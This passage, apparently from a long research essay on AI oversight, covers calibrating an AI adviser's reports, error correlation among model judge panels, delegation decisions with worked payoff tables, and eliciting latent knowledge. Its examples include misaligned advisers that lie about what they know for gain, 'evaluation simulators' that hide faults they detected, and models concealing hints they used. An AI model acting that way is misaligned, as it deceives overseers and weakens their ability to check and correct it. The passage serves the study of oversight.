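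Suppose that the top group contains 100 changes to ordinary application code, 90 of them faulty, and 50 changes to the database, 30 of them faulty. The overall rate of 0.80 is wrong for both kinds. If blocking a faulty change gains 15 and blocking a sound one loses 85, the company could use the separate rates of 0.90 and 0.60 to block only the application changes and gain 500. With a difference this large, separate rates become more accurate on average after about ten checked cases. But if the true rates were 0.82 and 0.76, the developer would need more than 200 cases before separate rates were more accurate than one shared rate.

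Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, compared broad and narrow groups on software tasks. They had 14 open-weight models fix bugs, repair security flaws and respond to review comments, then corrected the models' confidence with Platt scaling. One version fitted a single curve to each task. The other sorted the cases into clusters of similar code and fitted a curve to each cluster, with the minimum cluster size set between 50 and 150 cases. The separate curves did better, mainly on review comments and less on the other two tasks. Lin and colleagues reported the cluster settings that scored best, which may overstate the separate curves' advantage because the single curve had no such settings.

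Their results also show that a correction can destroy information. When they measured a model's confidence over its whole output, the single curve often gave every fix nearly the same probability. Like the overseer's flat 0.20, such a correction doesn't help decide which fix to accept.

A developer can also group cases by the overseer's own first estimate, since the right weight depends on how good the overseer is. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 703 people playing a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI system's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The system was perfectly calibrated, but in one group the experimenters chose visible cards that tended to mislead players about how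 to adjust that probability.

In that group, red could be up to 20 percentage points less likely when both the player and the system were more confident of it. The experimenters then used data from other players to recalibrate the system separately for different levels of player confidence, which cut the largest such drop to 12 points. Players made the best available guess about 2 percentage points more often, but the evidence of a gain was strong only where their first guess had already been right. For most overseers, this gain may not justify checking the extra cases.

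### Severe errors that an average hides

The Brier score does not weight faults by severity. If the adviser gives a risk of 0.05 to a change that leaks the customer database, this adds 0.9025 to its total of 90.25, as much as a misspelt log message given the same risk would. A developer should therefore keep a separate record of severe faults.

That record will usually be too short to be reassuring. If none of n checked cases contains a severe fault, the true rate of severe faults could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For the 700 changes rated 0.05, that upper limit is about 1 in 230. If a severe fault costs $1 million, the expected loss could be up to $4,300 for each change the company merges. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checked changes without a severe fault.

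A quicker method is to plant severe faults in test changes and see how the adviser rates them. If it rates all 60 planted faults as high risk, it probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of faults like these. Real faults may be harder to spot, though, so the company should still send changes to its most sensitive code to an engineer, however low the reported risk.

### When a record expires

A track record describes particular versions of both systems. Updating the adviser may change how often its reports of 0.90 are right, so the developer has to measure the rates again. Updating the overseer doesn't change that rate, but it affects how the overseer responds to the reports and which mistakes the two systems share. A new prompt or tool can have the same effects as a new model.

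A developer who starts the record again can sometimes reuse the old cases. Which of the old changes were faulty doesn't depend on the adviser, so the developer can have the new version rate them and calculate new rates immediately. This isn't a fair test if the new version may have seen the outcomes in training.

A record can also become out of date when neither system has changed. In the code-review example, the adviser reports 0.90 for 60 per cent of faulty changes and 3.75 per cent of sound ones. If the company's programmers became more careful and only 10 per cent of changes were faulty, just 64 per cent of the changes rated 0.90 would be faulty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes work by Li and Yang in which about 50 new labelled examples restored most of a model's calibration after such a shift. Their method assumes that the model still ranks cases well and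 only its level of confidence needs adjusting, so a developer should check the ranking as well as the confidence.

### When two advisers agree

A second adviser can add evidence only if it doesn't simply repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose two advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time on a question with two equally likely answers, and they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so the chance that they are right is 0.64/0.68 = 0.94. If the second adviser copies the first in half of cases and otherwise answers independently, the two probabilities are 0.72 and 0.12, and the chance falls to 0.86. If it always copies, the chance is 0.80, the same as with one adviser.

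If two advisers like the code-review adviser both report 0.90, the chance of a fault is 0.98 if they are independent, 0.86 if the second copies the first half the time, and 0.80 if it always does. Wrongly treating them as independent is the same mistake as counting a repeated report twice.

*Condorcet's jury theorem*, published in 1785, explains the appeal of large panels. If advisers are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what an overseer should expect to see from such a panel. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, a unanimous panel is right with probability

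1/(1 + (q/p)^K).

Disagreement is also normal. With 20 independent advisers that are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61 per cent of cases. If each adviser's accuracy is below 80 per cent, a split with at least two dissenters is more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a split panel has failed, although it should trust a narrow majority less. For 14 advisers with 70 per cent accuracy, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time overall but only about 85 per cent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

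Too little disagreement can be a sign that two advisers aren't independent. Two independent advisers with 80 per cent accuracy should disagree 32 per cent of the time, but if one copies the other's answer half the time, they disagree only 16 per cent of the time. A developer can measure disagreement without knowing any outcomes. However, easy questions also reduce disagreement. If the advisers were always right on half the questions and right 60 per cent of the time on the rest, they would disagree 24 per cent of the time with no copying. The paper by Sasahara and colleagues contains only theory and simulations, so it doesn't show how independent real AI advisers are.

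### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated the *effective number of votes*,

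k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that the judges err independently, and 1 means that they always err together. The average was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391 = 2.6.

The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single judge (71.8 per cent) and well below the figure of about 94 per cent expected if the errors had been independent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped. Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the sample deliberately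 included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on the 179 easiest pairs, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

Other panels give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. It tested five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5).

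| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models came from different companies and were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but together they were worth less than one and a half independent votes. Increasing the effective number of votes doesn't guarantee better answers. Adding weaker models to a larger panel of leading ones raised that number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models.

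Correlated panels can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing the answer that three different models agreed on beat choosing one model's most frequent answer by 1.4 to 16.7 percentage points on the four benchmarks that still had room for improvement.

### Estimating dependence from shared errors

A developer can estimate the correlation from checked cases by counting how often two advisers are wrong together. Suppose each is wrong on 40 of 200 cases. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 8. If they are actually both wrong on 24, or 12 per cent, the correlation is

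(0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20)/(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5.

We would expect this if, half the time, the second adviser copied the first. The two are worth 2/(1 + 0.5) = 1.33 votes. Putting 1.33 in place of K in the formula for a unanimous panel gives 0.86, close to the exact answer. This shortcut is less reliable for larger panels. For Kohli's nine judges, it gives an accuracy of about 83 per cent for unanimous verdicts, well below the actual 91 per cent.

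Kohli found that the estimate stabilized after about 200 cases, and the methods that Hossain and colleagues tested need about 100 trusted labels. But an average correlation can hide a group of judges that fail together on one kind of question. Hossain and colleagues constructed such a case by reversing some of the correct answers. The average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority had become less reliable.

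With only two advisers, the developer can avoid the formula by treating each pair of reports as a single report. For example, it groups all the cases where both advisers reported 0.90 and uses the rate of faults among them, which reflects any dependence between the advisers. If each adviser has three possible reports, two advisers require nine groups and ten require 59,049, so a large panel requires a simpler model of how errors overlap.

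### An overseer from the adviser's own family

An overseer that checks its adviser's answer acts as a second adviser, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if it would have made the same mistake. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves, from their own family, and from any model whose solutions resembled theirs. Checking by a model from another family improved accuracy the most.

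In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had given them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how hard each model's errors were to spot. At those odds, a checker that accepted 30 per cent of other models' wrong answers would accept 50 to 79 per cent of its own.

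We can work out how much to discount the agreement. Suppose the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and the overseer approves 95 per cent of right answers. If the overseer also approves 30 per cent of wrong answers, its approval raises the chance that the adviser is right to 0.93. If it approves 70 per cent of wrong answers because the adviser belongs to the same model family, the chance rises only to 0.84. A system that defers only when the chance is at least 0.85 would therefore defer in the first case but not in the second.

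Using another company's model isn't a sufficient safeguard. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the *SynthAVE* panel, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. However, these judges were assessing material from elsewhere. An overseer checks the adviser's own answer, and the studies of self-checking found a clearer effect in that situation. A developer should assume that a same-family overseer shares many of its adviser's errors until checked cases show otherwise, and should measure the overlap for other pairs too.

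*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the closest test to the code-review example. Song used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

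## Deciding whether to delegate when goals and options differ

Even if an overseer knows from a track record exactly how to read its adviser's reports, it still has to decide whether the adviser should act on its own. An adviser can be right about which changes are faulty and still make choices the company doesn't want, because it has different goals or because it can do things the overseer can't. Herrmann and colleagues therefore separate three quantities: *accuracy*, how good the adviser's credences are; *alignment*, how closely its goals match the overseer's; and *reach*, the range of decisions and options available to it.

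An adviser that falls short on credences, goals or reach can still be worth using if it is strong on another of the three. People use financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more about investing. Reach can also differ between advisers with identical credences and goals. For example, an adviser with permission to deploy code has a wider reach than one that can only comment on it.

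### Delegating every decision

If the overseer and the adviser share goals, the overseer should be willing to delegate every decision exactly when it totally trusts the adviser. If their goals may differ, the condition must also take the adviser's goals into account.

Let u(a) be how good the outcome of an action a is by the overseer's standards, and v(a) how good it is by the adviser's. The overseer may be unsure of both the adviser's credences and its goals, so let k be one combination of the two that the adviser might have. E is again the overseer's expectation, and A is the expectation of an adviser with combination k. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the overseer should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for every k and every pair of actions a and b,

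if E[u(a) | k] > E[u(b) | k], then A(v(a)) > A(v(b)).

If learning the adviser's credences and goals would leave the overseer preferring a to b, the adviser must prefer a to b too. So the two must roughly agree about what is likely. If the adviser thinks X is more likely than Y, an overseer that learned the adviser's credences and goals couldn't think Y more likely than X.

The proof constructs a decision in which a disagreement does harm. Suppose the overseer would prefer a on learning that the adviser has combination k, but an adviser with that combination prefers b. The decision is between two plans that are identical unless the adviser has combination k, in which case the first plan does a and the second does b. An adviser with combination k picks the second plan. The overseer would expect to do better by fixing the first plan in advance, so it shouldn't delegate this decision.

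The proof assumes that plans like these are always available. It also assumes that the adviser is certain of its own credences and goals, which rules out the modest advisers that total trust allows. Under these assumptions, the condition is about as demanding as it could be, because the adviser can differ from the overseer only where the overseer is indifferent.

### Delegating one kind of decision

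A company that only wants help blocking code changes doesn't need an adviser it would trust with everything. Suppose it gains 50 for each faulty change it blocks outright, loses 50 for each sound change it blocks, and lets the code-review adviser decide. The adviser acts on its own credences of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90 that a change is faulty, and its goals determine how high that credence must be before it blocks the change.

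| Adviser blocks above | Changes blocked | Faulty | Company's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.05 | 1,000 | 200 | −30,000 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 300 | 165 | 1,500 |
| 0.30 to 0.90 | 150 | 120 | 4,500 |
| More than 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company's threshold is 0.50, but an adviser with any threshold between 0.30 and 0.90 makes the same choices. The company considers the harm of blocking a sound change equal to the benefit of blocking a faulty one, while such an adviser could consider the harm anywhere from 0.43 to 9 times the benefit. Even an adviser that also blocks the changes it rates at 0.30 does better than the overseer, which would block nothing and score 0. Delegating does harm only if the adviser blocks everything.

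Differences in goals can even offset errors in credences. At stakes of 15 and 85, an adviser with exactly the company's goals would overestimate the risk, block the whole top group, and lose 750. An adviser that disliked blocking sound changes more than the company does, and so required a probability of 0.95 before blocking, would lose nothing because it would block nothing.

The amount of alignment the company needs therefore depends on how varied the decisions are. Delegating a whole field of work, such as AI safety research, is more like delegating every decision than delegating this one.

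### A better-informed adviser with different goals

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and alignment with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. The overseer receives that amount if the box is opened and nothing if it stays closed. An overseer deciding on its own should always open the box, for an average payoff of 2.

The adviser knows more because it learns one value that is not in the box, but its goals may differ from the overseer's. When it opens the box, it receives either 4 more or 3 less than the overseer, with equal probability. The next table compares what it does in each case with what an adviser that shares the overseer's goals does.

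| Value ruled out | Average of the other two | Same goals | Shifted by +4 | Shifted by −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves closed |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves closed | Opens | Leaves closed |
| Overseer's average payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

When the adviser and overseer have the same goals, the adviser's extra knowledge raises the overseer's average payoff from 2.00 to 2.33. A shift of +4 makes the adviser open every box, so its knowledge goes unused. A shift of −3 makes it too cautious. The overseer's payoff from delegating averages 1.92 over the two shifts, which is less than 2.00, so the overseer should keep the decision.

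This verdict is easy to overturn. Any shift between −1.5 and +1 would leave all the adviser's choices unchanged. The overseer should also delegate if it thought there was more than a 20 per cent chance that the adviser had no shift, because 0.2 × 2.33 + 0.8 × 1.92 = 2.00.

The overseer could also ask the adviser which value it ruled out and then decide for itself. If the adviser told the truth, this would earn 2.33 whatever the adviser's goals. But an adviser that gets an extra 4 from every opened box has a reason to say it ruled out −5.

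Herrmann and colleagues also conclude that the overseer shouldn't delegate to the shifted adviser, but they use a net score instead of the average payoff. The score is the total loss from wrong choices minus the total gain from right ones, so lower is better. The gain they print for this example doesn't match their table, though correcting it doesn't change their conclusion. A bigger problem is that the score counts a missed gain twice, once as a loss and once as a missing gain. By that definition, the overseer scores better (−2.00) than the adviser with the same goals (−1.83), even though delegating to that adviser gives a higher average payoff. A developer who applies the framework should compare average payoffs.

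### Reach

Herrmann and colleagues isolate reach by giving the two parties the same credences and goals but different boxes. The overseer faces one of the first three boxes below at random, and the adviser faces one of the full five. Each box is equally likely to contain any of its listed values.

| Box | Possible values | Average | Best choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Open | 2.00 |
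| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Either | 0 |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave closed | 0 |
| 4 (adviser only) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Open | 2.50 |
| 5 (adviser only) | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Open | 5.00 |

The overseer averages (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 per box. The adviser averages (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.90, although it makes the same choices on the boxes they share. The overseer would still benefit from delegating if the adviser charged up to 1.23 per box.

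Even a hostile adviser can be worth using if the options available to it are good enough. If it had to open either box 4 or box 5, the worst it could do would be to choose box 4, which yields 2.50 on average, more than the overseer can expect from its own best box.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser with wider reach can also have worse options. Suppose boxes 4 and 5 each contained −10 and the adviser opened them because it earned a commission. The overseer's average would fall to (2 − 10 − 10)/5 = −3.60. An adviser with the overseer's goals would leave them closed, but the average would still drop to 0.40 because two of its five boxes would yield nothing.

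Herrmann and colleagues answer that the framework already allows for an adviser with options the overseer lacks, because it compares the overseer's choices on the problems it would face with the adviser's choices on the problems the adviser would face. They are right, but the overseer has to know what the extra options would lead to. They mention sophisticated manipulation as an option that an AI system might have and people lack. An overseer has no record from which to estimate how much harm an option like that would do.

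Limiting an adviser's reach is usually easier than estimating the effects of that reach, since a developer can withhold permissions directly but can't directly set the adviser's goals. Permissions don't limit every kind of influence, though. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. An AI system that proposes the options can gain real authority even if managers still approve each decision. For example, an adviser that can't merge anything but suggests three possible repairs to an engineer has in practice ruled out all the others.

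### Learning by trial

An overseer could delegate some decisions, keep others and compare the results, instead of estimating the three quantities. This is a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice between options whose average payoffs are unknown. Herrmann and colleagues simulated it with a standard method called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus to each option's average payoff so far and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options that have been tried less. In their preliminary simulations, the method settled on the better option as long as payoffs didn't vary too much.

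Learning can be slow when they do vary. In the first box example, delegating to the shifted adviser lowers the average payoff by only 0.08 per box, while single payoffs range from −5 to 8. The overseer would need about 27,000 trials of each option for the difference to reach two standard errors. The delay hardly matters here, because the wrong choice loses so little.

An adviser's track record can be misleading when a single mistake can be ruinous. Suppose an adviser saves $5 on each decision but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of causing a $1 million loss. Delegating then costs an average of $95 per decision. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the first 1,000 decisions will all avoid such a loss, and an overseer that relied on those results would conclude that it should delegate more.

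Bandit methods try every option at least once, assuming that later gains will make up for early mistakes. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a setting where gains are limited but losses are not, and the learner can always abstain without loss. The paper proves that a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. It proposes a learner that acts only in cases similar enough to one where acting is known to be safe. But if every case is very unfamiliar, no method can learn safely.

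A learner can also ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that a learner must in general either keep asking a mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If similar cases call for similar actions and the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the learner can ask less and less often while becoming nearly as safe as the mentor. An overseer could likewise send unfamiliar cases to an engineer, but the guarantee would only be that it becomes nearly as safe as that engineer.

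Herrmann and colleagues accept that learning by trial becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, and they recommend calculating in advance for high-impact or one-off decisions. But the overseer has the least evidence to use in the calculation for those decisions.

### Advisers without stable preferences

The theorem assumes that the adviser has fixed goals and always picks the action with the highest expected value. Language models come close in some tests. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, scoring between 0.957 and 1.000, where 1 means no such cycles. But they violated another common assumption, that adding a third option doesn't change the relative appeal of the first two. A company that has watched an adviser choose between merging and blocking therefore can't be sure how it will choose once it can also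 rewrite the code.

The preferences that a model expresses may not guide its work either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted rankings that predicted 94 per cent of their other choices. The models then did writing tasks, including essays, for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Blind judges preferred entries written for a highly ranked outcome over those written for a low-ranked one only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt urged the model to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better work. A developer who learned an adviser's preferences by asking about outcomes might therefore use the wrong v to predict what it will do.

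Preferences also vary with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models' broad priorities stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

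A change of that size could matter in the code-review example. Suppose an adviser normally shares the company's view that blocking a sound change does as much harm as blocking a faulty one does good. If the adviser gave the harm 2.47 times as much weight, its threshold for blocking would rise from 0.50 to 0.71, but its choices would stay the same. If it gave the good 2.47 times as much weight instead, its threshold would fall to 0.29. It would then start blocking the changes it rates at 0.30, and the company's score would drop from 4,500 to 1,500.

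Herrmann and colleagues reply that real systems are even harder to trust with everything than ideal ones, but this supports only their warning against universal delegation. For a single kind of decision, they have a better defence that they don't make explicitly. Comparing average payoffs requires only a prediction of what the adviser will choose, whether or not a fixed set of goals explains its choices. The developer can predict this from the adviser's past choices if they come from the same task, with the same options and similar prompts.

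### When nobody can say how misaligned the adviser is

Another objection is that the overseer needs probabilities for the goals its adviser might have, and nobody knows these for a trained model. Herrmann and colleagues point out that earlier economic models of delegation were worse, because they assumed the agent's bias was known exactly. They suggest estimating an adviser's goals with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers goals from behaviour, but the overseer still has to supply the initial probabilities.

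The method in *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) needs only one number, the probability that the adviser is aligned. It assumes that an aligned adviser reports truthfully and a misaligned one may say anything, and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed average payoff. The overseer should generally accept moderate reports as they are and treat extreme ones as less extreme. An overseer with only two actions and no information of its own should usually either follow the adviser completely or ignore it.

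In the code-review example with stakes of 50 and 50, an aligned adviser has the company block the top group, which earns 4,500. The worst a misaligned adviser could do is have the company block the other 850 changes, of which only 80 are faulty, and lose 34,500. Following the adviser is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that it is aligned is above 34,500/(34,500 + 4,500), or about 88 per cent.

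A cap on the number of blocked changes would help a lot. If the company never blocked more than 150, an aligned adviser would still earn 4,500, and a misaligned one could lose at most 6,750, by choosing 150 changes from the safest group. The required probability would fall to 60 per cent, and the company wouldn't need to know anything more about the adviser's goals.

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study limits of this kind without using a probability that the AI system is aligned. A designer decides how many people in each group will receive a medical treatment, and the system chooses which people. The designer weighs the best possible result against the worst. If the system may use any information, every improvement in the best case makes the worst case worse by the same amount, because the information that helps an aligned system find the people who would benefit also helps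 a misaligned one avoid them.

The designer can improve this trade-off by withholding information. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 8 of every 18 patients would benefit from a treatment and the other 10 would be harmed. If the system has unrestricted information and treats 8 patients, it helps all 8 at best and harms all 8 at worst. Suppose the designer instead allows 3 treatments and limits the data so that at least a third of any group the system can single out would benefit. At best, all 3 patients benefit. At worst, 1 benefits and 2 are harmed, a net loss of 1. The system is worth using if the designer gives the best result more than half the weight in the first case, or more than a quarter in the second.

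So a less accurate adviser can be the better one to delegate to when its goals are in doubt. This depends on the adviser being unable to infer the missing information from the data it has, which is harder to guarantee for more capable advisers.

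## What cannot be measured in opaque systems

The methods so far use only a system's reports, its choices and what happens afterwards. A developer can also read every number inside a neural network, but nobody can yet reliably translate those numbers into what the network believes. The developer therefore can't tell from them whether an adviser reports what it believes, or whether it has a single belief to report. The developer has to rely on the adviser's record, which covers only questions whose answers someone can check.

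### Whether the adviser reports what it believes

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including those about things its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

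In a *causal influence diagram*, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Some variables are facts about the world, some are the system's decisions, and one is the score the system is trained to maximise. An arrow into a decision means that the system sees that variable before deciding.

The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine, which affects these measurements. The system may still be able to infer whether the sun was shining, perhaps better than its developers can. The developers see only the same report, so they can't check an answer about sunshine against the truth, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

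Friedl and colleagues call an answer *honest* if it is the one the system considers most likely, and *truthful* if it is correct. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. They prove that, under certain conditions, the honest answer is also the truthful one if the system is sufficiently capable and its observations settle the question. Rewarding correct answers then also rewards honesty, but problems arise with questions that nobody could score in training.

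The theorem is about *robustly capable* systems, which make the best available choice even when conditions change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, while the developers check the system's answers against another weather station. A robustly capable system that learns of the fault will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

Suppose an evaluator scores answers about sunshine by looking only at the temperature, and this gives the right verdict on every day in the training data. Training could then produce either a system that reports its own best guess or an *evaluation simulator*, which reports what the evaluator would say.

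| Day | Evaluator's verdict | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry, in training | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Cool and wet, in training | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Cold, dry and still, after training | Not sunny | Sunny | Not sunny |

Both systems get full marks in training, so the scores do not favour the honest one. The proof generalises this. "Give the most likely answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" are different goals, but the same behaviour is best for both if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The two goals lead to different answers under any other conditions where the evaluator would make mistakes. A training method that does not favour one robustly capable system over another may therefore produce a system with either goal.

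If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, a system scores higher by repeating them than by answering honestly, so every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the system can't learn to predict them.

Friedl and colleagues also apply the argument to a system that judges whether code is correct, much like the adviser in the code-review example. Suppose engineers check the 700 changes that the adviser rates at 0.05 and find 35 faults, the number its ratings imply. But another 35 changes have faults too subtle for the engineers to notice. The adviser might have detected these and still reported 0.05, because it learned to predict what engineers would say. Its record would look perfectly calibrated, and random audits by the same engineers wouldn't reveal the problem.

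A proper scoring rule doesn't help here, because if the developer applies it to the engineers' verdicts, the adviser does best to report the probability that an engineer will call the change faulty, rather than the probability that it is faulty. Friedl and colleagues also point out that scoring rules give a respondent a reason to be honest while someone is scoring it, whereas the aim here is to train a system that stays honest even without scoring.

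The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty, so a method that produced an honest system 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with it. It also doesn't show which of the two systems real training tends to produce. And it covers only methods that are indifferent between robustly capable systems, which excludes any method that looks inside the network and favours honest reporters. Friedl and colleagues leave such methods to future work. The problem also doesn't arise where the evaluator would never be wrong, as when a computer checks a formal proof.

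Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The real problem may be harder in this respect than the one in the theorem, because if the system's concepts don't match ours, it isn't clear what an honest answer to our question would be.

### Whether there is a single belief to report

This definition of honesty assumes that the system considers some answer the most likely. The theorems on deference make the stronger assumption that the adviser has one coherent set of probabilities. But Pal and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence often doesn't match its actions.

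Looking inside the network can add another conflicting number. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between hazard detection from a model's internal representations and in its output. The model often didn't use hazard information that was present in the network.

Suppose the adviser states a probability of 0.90 that each change in its top group is faulty. A *probe*, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal activity, gives 0.70. When the adviser makes the decision itself, it blocks these changes only if the break-even point is below 0.75, which suggests a credence of 0.75. Since 80 per cent of the changes are faulty, the stated 0.90 fails the test for total trust, while 0.75 would pass. The theorems don't determine which number to use as the adviser's credence.

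The adviser may have one belief that some of these methods fail to measure, or it may have no definite belief. Philosophers disagree about what would settle this. Some think beliefs are internal representations, in which case a better probe might find the adviser's credence. Others think beliefs are patterns of behaviour, in which case an adviser that behaves inconsistently may have no exact credence.

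Philosophers often describe an *indeterminate* credence with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Here the range would be 0.70 to 0.90. If blocking the change is worthwhile at any probability above 0.50, it is worthwhile across the whole range, so the disagreement doesn't matter. If blocking is worthwhile only above 0.85, the right choice depends on where in the range the probability falls, and the overseer should consult the adviser's record or send the change to an engineer.

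The adviser's track record remains usable because it doesn't depend on what the adviser believes. The overseer can still treat a stated "0.90" as 0.80, as it would correct a thermometer with a constant error. It can also compare average payoffs before delegating one kind of decision, because this only requires predicting what the adviser will do.

We can't infer from total trust that deference is right for every decision unless a coherent set of credences underlies the system's behaviour. Without one, good results at stakes of 50 and 50 are only weak evidence about results at stakes of 15 and 85, so the developer has to test each kind of decision separately.

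The same is true when the overseer is an AI system. It may say that it gave the adviser's report little weight when the report largely determined its answer. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models often didn't mention hints they had used. A developer should therefore change the report, keep everything else the same, and measure how the answer changes. If changing the report from 0.90 to 0.30 lowers the overseer's credence from 0.74 to 0.32, the report's weight is 0.42/0.60 = 0.7, whatever weight the overseer says it gave the report. This measures the report's influence in that setting, but doesn't explain it. It also doesn't show that the overseer thinks the report is correct, since Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopt answers they have judged wrong.

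### Trust between bounded reasoners

An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from an adviser with the same evidence and starting assumptions, because it would already have drawn every conclusion the adviser could. Real systems are *bounded*, meaning they have limited time and memory. An adviser that has read the same code as the overseer may still know better because it spent longer tracing what the code does. The overseer then has to decide whether to accept a conclusion it hasn't worked out for itself.

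*Legitimate Deliberation*, an online essay, asks what could justify accepting an AI system's word, as opposed to just being swayed by a persuasive system. It starts from *endorsement*, also called reflection. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should endorse all its own future beliefs. The essay calls this unrealistic for people, who forget what they had for lunch and reason badly when drunk or exhausted, so they have to be selective even in trusting their future selves.

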